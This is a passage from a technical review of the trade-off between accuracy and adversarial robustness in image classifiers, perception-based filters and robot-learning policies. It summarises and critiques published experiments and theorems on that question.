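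### Networks that use too little of the picture

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces networks much less robust than the task allows. Their simplest task has d classes with one picture each, and every picture consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. Two such pictures are typically about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest picture can tolerate perturbations of length up to about √(2d)/2. For d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, this is about 39.

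Now take a linear network whose output for each class is exactly 1 on that class's picture and 0 on all the others. To be 0 on the other d − 1 pictures, an output can't depend on any direction in which they lie. That leaves one direction, and the class's own picture typically extends only about 1 unit along it, although its full length is about 55. An attacker who changes that small component can flip the answer with a perturbation of a few units, however large d is, so the network is only about 1/√d as robust as the best classifier. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

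The network's fragility comes from requiring outputs of exactly 1 and 0, not from the task itself. A linear network that instead scored each input by how closely it matched each class's picture would still label all d pictures correctly, and would be almost as robust as the best classifier.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on trained networks. In a related task with 12 input numbers, their theory predicted that linear networks would be 0.33 times as robust as the best classifier on average, and they measured 0.36. They also altered four pictures of springer spaniels to try to make a large ImageNet network classify them as Afghan hounds. They took half the distance from each picture to the nearest picture of an Afghan hound as the best classifier's tolerance, and the perturbations they found were 6% to 8% of that length. This estimate of the tolerance is rough because nobody knows the best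 classifier for photographs.

They also argue that a fragile feature may be a small part of a robust one, so a robust classifier would need to use more of the picture rather than ignore fragile features as bad evidence. If that holds for photographs, robustness need not reduce accuracy. But the theorems mostly concern linear networks and Gaussian data, and the experiments used ordinary training. These results explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but not why adversarially trained ones lose accuracy on clean images.

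Adding random noise to the training pictures doesn't solve the problem. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. Typically, about 90% of test pictures were vulnerable to a small attack. For each vulnerable picture they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as large as the attack, and these changed the answer for only 0.17% of the pictures. They proved that the chance of a random perturbation crossing a nearby flat decision boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Training with large random noise barely reduced the vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The kind of extra data therefore matters as well as the amount.

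Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. The resulting images usually look like noise to people. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real pictures of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. As a result, almost any picture is close to one that the network would assign to that class.

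Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when this number of dimensions was lower. Even the most robust networks remained far from the figure for real pictures, so they had plenty of room to improve. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra dimensions cause fragility. Salvatore and colleagues support a causal link by calculating that a randomly placed ellipsoid gets closer to a typical point as its number of dimensions rises, but a trained network doesn't place its classes at random.

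### The proposed uncertainty principle

*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (first released in 2022, published in 2025) makes the boldest claim of a permanent limit. It treats a network's loss function like a wave function in quantum mechanics, where a particle's position and momentum can't both be sharply defined.

For a given label, divide the loss at each input by a constant, so that the square of the result, ψ², integrates to 1 over all inputs. ψ² then has the form of a probability distribution. Let σₓ be the standard deviation of one input number, such as a pixel value, under this distribution. Let σₚ be the square root of the integral of (∂ψ/∂x)², which measures how steeply ψ changes with that number. The same mathematics as in quantum mechanics gives

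σₓσₚ ≥ 1/2.

In the paper's interpretation, a small σₓ means high accuracy and a large σₚ means vulnerability to attack, so greater accuracy would necessarily increase vulnerability.

The inequality is a standard result for functions that fall to zero at the edges of their domain, but a network's loss needn't do so. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a loss that is constant over this interval has σₓ = 0.29 and σₚ = 0. Their product is 0, which violates the inequality.

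Interpreting σₓ as a measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. ψ² is largest where the loss is largest, so σₓ describes how widely the inputs with high loss are spread over all possible images, almost all of which look like noise. Test accuracy depends only on how the network classifies real pictures. Dividing the loss by a constant also removes its overall size, so a network with a thousandth of the loss on every input would have the same σₓ and σₚ.

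Even where the inequality holds, it can't establish a trade-off, because it applies to every function with the required properties, including the loss of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Such a classifier exists when two classes are far enough apart.

The experiments don't settle the question either. The 2022 version of *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* followed three networks during ordinary training on handwritten digits. In one, clean accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.2% while robust accuracy fell from 60% to 46%. In the other two, both accuracies rose. The paper attributes this to the two networks not having reached the bound yet, but it never calculates how close any of the three was. The 2025 version says that this calculation is intractable for modern networks, and without it the principle is compatible with either result.

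### Extra pixels as a test

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trade-off in a more controlled way. It spreads the pixels of each CIFAR-10 picture over a larger grid and fills the gaps with a constant value. This raised a network's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, but its robust accuracy fell from 0.07% to 0.00% under a 20-step attack that could change both the original and the added pixels.

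That fall is too small to show a trade-off, since the network had almost no robustness to begin with. Bai and colleagues got a more informative result when they attacked the expanded pictures, then reset the inserted pixels to their constant value before the network classified them. Accuracy under attack returned to 88%. They concluded that the network had become extremely sensitive to pixels that never changed during training, and that higher accuracy inevitably brings such sensitivity.

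The 88% isn't a reliable measure of robust accuracy, because the attacker didn't know about the reset. An attacker who did would look for the most harmful changes to the original pixels alone. The longer attack clearly didn't find those changes, since a shorter, ten-step attack left only 60% accuracy after the reset. Bai and colleagues say they meant the reset as a diagnosis, not an unbeatable defence.

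The result also depends on the size of the grid. When the grid was twice as wide and high as the original, instead of five times, clean accuracy was 95.13% and accuracy after the reset was 0.01%. In that network, the original pixels alone were enough for the attack to succeed. The experiment shows that training can leave a network sensitive to directions in which its data never vary, but not that accuracy requires this sensitivity, because a designer could vary the inserted pixels during training or discard them before the network sees the picture.

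### Mixing an ordinary network with a robust one

Comparing a trained network with a random mixture of two others can test whether current training reaches the best trade-off curve. Suppose a system answers with a robust network 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, choosing at random after the attacker has altered the picture. Its clean accuracy is the weighted average of the two networks' clean accuracies. Its robust accuracy is at least 90% of the robust network's, even if every attack on the ordinary network succeeds. If a single trained network does worse than the mixture, it can't be on the best curve for systems that may answer at random.

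The table applies this test to Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results without dropout. The mixture combines their ordinary network with the TRADES network with a weight of 6. In each row, the proportions give the mixture the same robust accuracy as the single network.

| Single network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.5% | 83.5% | 85.4% |
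| Robust self-training | 41.8% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 43.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 46.6% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

The mixture outperforms three of the four networks by up to about 2 percentage points, so at least that much of their lost accuracy comes from the training method. These differences are small enough that another training run might change some of them, and a stronger attack could lower the robust accuracies.

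A system can also average the probabilities that the two networks give to each label, instead of choosing one network at random. If the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and puts the correct label ahead of every other by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points, the ordinary network can't change the answer. When the lead is smaller, the ordinary network can, which lets it correct the robust network's mistakes. But Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to their answer on pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. The ordinary network would therefore often determine the answer, including when an attacker had fooled it. The designer would have to give the robust network more weight or sharpen its probabilities first, which helps only if that network is more confident when it is right than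 when it is wrong.

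## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation reduce robustness to another?

Training a network to resist one kind of perturbation can make it more vulnerable to another. Of all the results on classifiers, this one looks most like Bode's integral, because sensitivity seems to move from one type of perturbation to another instead of disappearing. But the gains and losses don't have to balance. Nobody has shown that total sensitivity is conserved for classifiers of real images, and in several experiments robustness to many kinds of perturbation rose together.

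### Sensitivity at each spatial frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive networks are at each spatial frequency, much as a control engineer plots |S|. They scaled a single-frequency striped pattern to a fixed magnitude, added it to or subtracted it from test images, and recorded the network's error rate. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate for each pattern, with the broadest stripes at the centre and the finest at the edges.

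On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. On images with noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

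Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while random noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so noise hides fine detail first. A network trained on noisy pictures therefore learns to rely on broad shapes and shading, but fog and changes in contrast alter these. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at five severities.

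| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
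| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Noise augmentation raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training raised accuracy on noise by less, and it too lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. It also changed the successful attacks from perturbations that contained all frequencies about equally to mostly low-frequency ones.

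AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations, which its designers tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. Training on the remaining transformations still improved accuracy on unaltered images and on every corruption except pixelation, but the heat map showed that the resulting network was more sensitive than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

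Frequency explains only part of this. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information in low frequencies. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) likewise traced networks' frequency sensitivity to the frequencies present in natural images. If that is right, the shape of a heat map depends partly on the training data.

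### Do the gains and losses balance?

For each corruption, we can divide a classifier's error rate by the ordinary network's and take the natural logarithm. The sum of these logarithms is a rough equivalent of Bode's integral. If the sum were conserved, it would be zero for every network. The table shows this calculation for Yin and colleagues' results, including those for a network that receives pictures with the lowest frequencies filtered out.

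| Training | Corruptions with fewer errors than ordinary training | Sum of log error ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 9 of 15 | −4.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8 of 15 | −1.0 |
| AutoAugment | 14 of 15 | −7.8 |
| Filter removing low frequencies | 0 of 15 | +5.4 |

The totals aren't close to zero or to each other. However, the 15 corruptions cover only some of the ways a picture can change, whereas Bode's integral covers every frequency. Training with AutoAugment may have made the model more vulnerable to something the benchmark leaves out. This is hard to rule out, but it isn't evidence for a conservation law, since such a law would have to specify what to add up.

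Some newer methods gain robustness to some corruptions and lose it to others, with little change on average. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on shrunken pictures for the first three quarters of training and on full-size ones afterwards. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on contrast and 1.2 on fog but fell by 2.5 on Gaussian noise. Average accuracy over 19 corruptions was 46.6%, compared with 46.8% for standard training. The method in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), which favours low frequencies, lost 1.91 points on noise but gained 0.27 overall.

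Other experiments show a similar trade-off between frequencies. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a common penalty on large weights made a network perform better on low-resolution pictures but worse under noise. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), fog reduced accuracy by up to 70% on tasks that depend on texture. Removing low frequencies from the pictures recovered up to 40%, but made the network more vulnerable to corruption of the high frequencies it now relied on.

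These methods mostly change which frequencies a network uses, but methods that add variety to the training pictures can do better. The second part of *FastDINOv2* added noise only to a random square of each picture. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on Gaussian noise, and by 0.6 to 1.9 points on fog, contrast and clean pictures. It fell by less than 2 points on five corruptions, including three kinds of blur. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 39.3% to 44.9%.

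Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined a million synthetic pictures with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of a painting. The combination, along with simpler transformations, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 93.5%, about what Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network scored on unaltered pictures. Repainting made the synthetic pictures less realistic by the usual measure but more useful for training. Siedel and colleagues think repainting replaces flawed synthetic textures, so the network learns more from shapes.

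Human vision is further evidence against a fixed total. People recognise objects using a band of spatial frequencies about one octave wide, so the highest frequency is about twice the lowest. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) found that 76 networks used bands of 2.3 to 6 octaves, and that both coarse and fine noise disturbed the networks without affecting people. People therefore recognise objects well while being insensitive to noise over a much wider range of frequencies than the networks are. But a narrow band doesn't necessarily make a network adversarially robust, since the network with the widest band was adversarially trained.

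*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent proposal for a general law. It refines the earlier comparison between a network's loss and a quantum wave function, and states that the product of two spreads is at least 1/2. One spread is the width of the band of difficult inputs, and the other is how much the network's sensitivity varies across those inputs. The bound sets only a minimum for the product, which can differ between networks. It also applies to one direction of change at a time, so it doesn't imply that reducing sensitivity in one direction increases it in another.

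### A task where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows an exact trade-off between perturbation types in an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues. The task has one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. One attacker may change every feature by a small amount, which is enough to reverse all the weak correlations. Another may concentrate the changes on a few features, as long as they add up to at most 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 but barely affects the average of the weak ones.

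Suppose the first attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1. The strong feature then usually indicates +1, and the weak ones indicate −1. If the second attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can distinguish these two cases, so any label it assigns is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so every classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%.

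With the numbers used earlier for this task, a classifier that relies on the strong feature scores 95% under the first attack and 5% under the second, while one that averages the weak features scores 0.13% and 99.87%, respectively.

For this pair of attacks, the total is conserved exactly, as in Bode's integral, but only because each attack makes an input indistinguishable from the other attack's result on an input with the opposite label. Robust accuracy is measured against the worst attack of each kind, so Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is an inequality in which the two robust accuracies add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer reaches this limit, with 50% for each. They proved nearly the same result for small changes to every feature paired with rotations and shifts of the picture. They cautioned that results for such simple distributions don't necessarily show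 that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several perturbation sets B₁, B₂ and so on. The average scheme finds the worst perturbation in each set and minimises

average over k of [ max over δ in Bₖ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The worst-case scheme replaces the average over k with a maximum, so it trains only on the perturbation that produces the highest loss for each picture. It targets union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation of every kind.

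On CIFAR-10, one attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, and the other could make changes totaling at most 2,000/255 over the whole picture.

| Training | Union accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% |
| Per-pixel attacks only | 16.4% |
| Total-change attacks only | 53.1% |
| Both, average scheme | 59.4% |
| Both, worst-case scheme | 61.1% |
| Highest possible if there were no trade-off | 66.2% |

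The last row comes from networks that were each trained and tested on one attack, which scored 71.0% and 66.2%. A single network that matched both could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, so the trade-off lowered union accuracy by at most about 5 points. For handwritten digits under per-pixel attacks and rotations, the best network scored 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

The trade-off is mild. The network trained only on total-change attacks correctly classified 53.4% of pictures under per-pixel attacks, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, so robustness to one kind of attack brought partial robustness to the other. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, which suggests that a shortage of data causes some of the loss. Mixed attacks are harder to resist, and blending per-pixel changes with rotations reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10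 from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Later work has narrowed the gap. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) took a network that resisted per-pixel attacks and trained it on total-change attacks. After one pass through the data, it had lost much of its original robustness. They reduced this loss by penalising the network when its answers to the two attacks differed, and reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 against three types of attack with stronger limits. *S2O* (2026) improves on earlier results by adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several sub-networks and chooses how to combine them for each picture. On CIFAR-100, it reached a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the best earlier method tested, with higher clean accuracy and better results against each attack separately.

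Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, came closest to measuring whether gains and losses cancel. They used 21 attacks, including adversarially chosen fog, snow and blur. They took a network that resisted per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, trained it briefly on one attack after another, and recorded how robustness to the other attacks changed each time. The changes summed to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains. Training on per-pixel attacks helped against most of the weather and distortion attacks, but training on most of those reduced robustness to per-pixel attacks.

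Starting from the same kind of network, Wang and colleagues then mixed all 21 attacks during training, choosing one at each step according to how much it had recently helped. Average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Choosing attacks at random did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from mixing them. Adding more types of attack still slightly reduced robustness to the per-pixel and similar attacks, so some trade-off remained. But total robustness isn't conserved, since it fell under one training schedule and rose under another.

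### Ignoring changes that matter

In a control loop, a smaller response to a disturbance is always welcome, but a classifier has to respond to changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that robust training can make a network ignore such changes, which they call excessive invariance.

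The problem arises because the distance between two pictures doesn't always match the difference in their meaning. Suppose that changing a 3 into a 5 takes a perturbation of size 2, while a smudge that leaves it a 3 has size 4. A network robust only to changes smaller than 2 may be fooled by the smudge, while one robust to changes of size 4 must also call the 5 a 3. A better measure of distance would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always matches people's labels is as hard as the classification task.

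In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits, either automatically or by hand, to look more like a similar digit from another class. Forty people labelled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and editing by hand changed it for 88%. When the automated method changed people's labels, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while one of the robust networks agreed only 8% of the time. Networks trained to resist larger perturbations did worse on these digits.

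One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those edited by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when that label no longer fitted the picture.

Ordinary test sets don't reveal this failure because they contain few ambiguous digits. Their digits are centred and tidy, so even a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8. Rotating and shifting the training pictures makes such features less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

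Changes to photographs are usually limited much more tightly than changes to digits, but they can also change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal test with a picture of a house altered by no more than the standard 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of a lecture audience saw the house as a road, as the network did. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

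Robust training can also bring a network closer to human perception. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated varied pictures that left the response of a network's output unit unchanged. People recognised the pictures made for a robust network more easily than those made for an ordinary one, so the robust network's invariances were closer to their own. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) cites a study which found that much larger changes that leave one network's answer the same carry over to other architectures far less well than ordinary adversarial examples do. The changes that a network wrongly ignores therefore seem to depend heavily on its design, which gives designers some room to reduce them.

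## What happens when a controller relies on a learned model?

Many robots and vehicles now use a camera and a trained network to measure their surroundings, and some also use a network to choose their movements. The network's errors enter a feedback loop, so each error can change what the camera records next. Such a system can be fragile in the way an optimal controller is, in the way a classifier is, or in both ways.

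### The most accurate filter is the most sensitive

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, by Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, considers a vehicle that uses a learned function to turn each camera image into a position measurement. The designer estimates from training data how noisy these measurements are, then tunes a filter that combines them with a model of the vehicle. In bad weather, the real noise may be much stronger than the designer estimated.

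As in LQG control, the filter uses the measurements to correct the model's predictions. The gain K sets the size of each correction, and a filter with K = 0 does not use the camera's measurements. P(K) is the filter's long-run mean squared error, summed over all the states, when the noise is as expected. The sensitivity S(K) is the rate at which this error grows as the measurement noise gets stronger. The Kalman filter minimises P(K).

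Let S\*(δ) be the lowest sensitivity of any filter whose error P(K) is at most δ. By the theorem, S\*(δ) falls strictly as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores the camera. The Kalman filter is therefore the most accurate and most sensitive filter on the curve of S\*(δ) against δ. The proof uses the filter that minimises S(K) + λP(K), which is unique for each positive weight λ. Its error falls strictly as λ grows, and any small change to its gain that lowers the error raises the sensitivity.

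Every filter on the curve is the Kalman filter for a camera noisier than expected. If the expected noise variance is r, the filter for weight λ is the Kalman filter for a variance of r + 1/λ. To guard against a variance up to γ higher than expected, the designer sets 1/λ to γ.

The theorem covers linear plants that are stable on their own and filters with a fixed gain. It doesn't rule out a filter that estimates the noise while running and adjusts its gain, which might do well in both clear and bad weather.

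### A worked example

Take a plant with one state, x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + w, and a measurement y = x + v. The process noise w has variance 1, and the measurement noise v has variance r, which the designer expects to be 1. After each correction the estimation error e follows

e(t + 1) = 0.9(1 − K)e(t) + (1 − K)w − Kv.

In the long run the variance of e no longer changes, which gives

P(K) = [(1 − K)² + K²r] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

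S(K) = K² / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²].

| Gain K | Error if r = 1 | Sensitivity | Error if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman filter) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 |

Lowering the gain from 0.60 to 0.50 raises the expected error by only 5% but cuts the sensitivity by about 24%. A small increase in robustness worsens performance only slightly, as in the cost bounds of Lee and colleagues. A gain of 0.30 raises the expected error by about 60%, and it beats the Kalman filter only if the noise variance turns out to be above 2.4.

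The filter in the last row is like the classifier that labels every picture "panda". Camera noise doesn't affect the filter, but it has the largest error in both columns.

### Rain in a driving simulator

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti took more realistic camera errors from CARLA, a driving simulator. Clear weather represented the training conditions, and rain represented unexpected ones. They designed six filters, each with a different limit on its error, and measured how much each filter's error grew in rain relative to its error in clear weather. The most accurate filter in clear weather had the largest relative increase. Neither the camera errors nor the vehicle model met the theorem's assumptions, so the pattern can occur outside the cases the theorem covers. But the same absolute increase in error is a smaller relative increase for a filter that was already less accurate in clear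 weather.

They also simulated a vehicle following a set path, using either the Kalman filter or a more robust one. The expected noise variance was 0.1, but the robust filter's gain suited a variance of about 3.4. The Kalman filter kept the vehicle closer to the path when the noise was near its expected level, and the robust filter did better when the variance rose to 2.5. The estimator's trade-off therefore also affected the vehicle's movement. They calculated the same trade-off curve for the whole loop whether they tuned the filter, the controller or both.

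### Adversarial training on a robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network uses camera images to detect gestures that switch this behaviour on or off. Another turns each scan from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, into one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay".

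They trained the gesture network adversarially, with perturbations of up to 1 or 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. For the following network, they used a generalisation of this method called safety-domain training. The designer specifies a region of possible scans and the commands allowed there, and training penalises the network's worst output anywhere in that region. The rule for this network was not to command forward motion when an object was within 20 cm in front. At level 1, the rule applied only if at least three neighbouring laser rays detected the object, while at level 2 one ray was enough. Level 3 also covered scans in which the other rays reached further. Training computes an upper bound on the worst error, so it can guarantee that the network obeys the rule.

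Each network then faced seven test scenarios, such as driving around boxes or down a narrow hallway.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 gestures misread |
| Gestures | Perturbations up to 1 step | 92.8% | 2 gestures misread |
| Gestures | Perturbations up to 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 gestures misread |
| Following | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 completed |
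| Following | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Following | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Following | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |

The ordinary following network completed every scenario, even though an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The safer networks were immune to that attack but failed at ordinary driving. Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did more harm than good, but the scenarios included no attacks, so the tests measured only the harm. A robot that is attacked often might still do better with one of the safer networks, though not with the level 3 network, which couldn't do the job at all.

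The study distinguishes three types of error. A transient error is a wrong answer on an isolated input when the network gets neighbouring inputs right. A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers slightly too far left. A conditional error is confined to one region of inputs. The gesture network's mistakes were spread across the scenarios, which Lechner and colleagues took as a sign of transient errors. The network for the following task made conditional errors. At levels 1 and 2, it failed only while moving forward, close to the border of the region where the rule forbids forward movement.

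Lechner and colleagues also proved that, on average, safety-domain training leaves larger errors outside the specified regions than inside them. They assumed that the total training loss stays at or above the limit that training enforces inside the regions, and the conclusion follows almost directly. The robot's failures are better evidence, though they come from one robot and seven scenarios.

### Newer training methods

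A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) checked whether newer methods had changed the result. The researchers trained 456 models, using larger networks, vision transformers (which process a picture as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's parameters during training.

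In one task, networks steered a simulated car using camera images. They learned from summer and winter drives, and each then drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Larger networks and vision transformers coped better with adversarial training, but none drove safely after training against large perturbations. Adversarial training made the networks more resistant to small pixel changes, but it also caused many more crashes in autumn, a condition missing from the training data.

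The following task improved only slightly. The largest network, with about 16 times as many parameters as the original, reached 78.7% accuracy at safety level 1, compared with 85.2% after ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues estimated from the earlier robot tests that the robot needs about 80% accuracy.

Gesture recognition gave a more encouraging result. The largest vision transformer, trained with strong perturbations and adversarial weight perturbation, had 89.7% robust accuracy and 88.9% accuracy on a new set of unaltered pictures. With ordinary training, the same network scored 20.8% and 85.9%, so robust training did not measurably reduce its accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the best network with ordinary training, a much smaller transformer, scored 94.1% on the new pictures, and the estimated requirement for this task was 90%. The attack was also fairly simple, so the robust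 accuracy may be overstated.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gains from the new methods by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving and following tasks better than the gesture task, where combining several methods closed most of the gap.

### Why accuracy can mispredict the whole loop

In the 2021 tests, the gesture network lost 5.6 points of accuracy but misread no more gestures than before, while the following network lost 7.9 points and failed two of seven scenarios. An accuracy of 84.7% was enough for following, but gesture recognition seemed to require more than 90%.

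Part of the reason is that accuracy gives every error the same weight, while feedback can correct only some of them. If the following network turns the robot the wrong way for a fraction of a second, the next scan shows the person off to one side, and the network can turn it back. But a misread gesture switches the robot into another mode, where it stays until it reads another gesture. Errors in a narrow hallway are harmful for a different reason, since the robot meets the same difficult scans repeatedly until it leaves.

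A network's errors also change the inputs it gets later. Suppose a robot makes a mistake with probability 0.1% at each of 100 steps. If it recovers at once, an average of 0.1 steps go wrong. If it can't recover because one mistake takes it into situations its training data never covered, the average is about 5 steps. This average grows in proportion to the length of the task in the first case, and roughly with the square of the length in the second. A test on a fixed set of pictures gives the same accuracy in both cases.

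In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain a weakness of vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they added noise to the movement commands of one such model, π₀. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely.

Making a network more robust on its own can destabilize the loop. For example, the controller u = −kx stabilizes the unstable plant x(t + 1) = 1.2x(t) + u only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 0.1, the controller barely responds to a measurement error, so it would appear very robust if tested alone, but in the loop x grows by 10% at every step.

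### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

The Lipschitz constant of a controller is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) limit this constant while training a policy, which maps each state to an action. The training algorithm has no model of the plant. It uses recordings of an expert's states and actions to search for the policy that best reproduces the expert's actions with a Lipschitz constant of at most α.

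Their guarantee applies to the whole loop. Let ζ be the largest measurement error and ε the largest difference between the learned policy's actions and the expert's. They prove that the state stays within the region covered by the analysis if

αζ + ε ≤ a limit set by the plant and the task.

Lowering α reduces the first term, but once α is below the expert's Lipschitz constant, the policy can no longer copy the expert exactly, so ε grows. The condition can therefore fail when the policy is too smooth as well as when it reacts too sharply.

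Al Makdah and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle whose expert was an LQR controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With α = 1, the policy learned the expert's rule exactly. With α = 0.1, it followed the path less well under normal conditions, but its performance hardly changed under measurement errors of up to 0.5, which clearly worsened the expert's. Raising α above 0.51 made no difference. They found the same pattern with a wheeled robot whose motion was nonlinear.

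These results suggest a trade-off, but the theorems give only upper bounds on the two losses, so they don't prove that one loss must rise when the other falls. The bounds also suggest that with few demonstrations, a smaller α might improve both normal performance and robustness. A larger α allows the policy to vary more between the recorded states, which can increase its worst error.

### When the robust policy is also the best one

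In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers often model an attack as an adversary that alters what the policy observes but not the true state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) cites a proof that, under such attacks, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. This result led many researchers to look for a compromise between reward and robustness.

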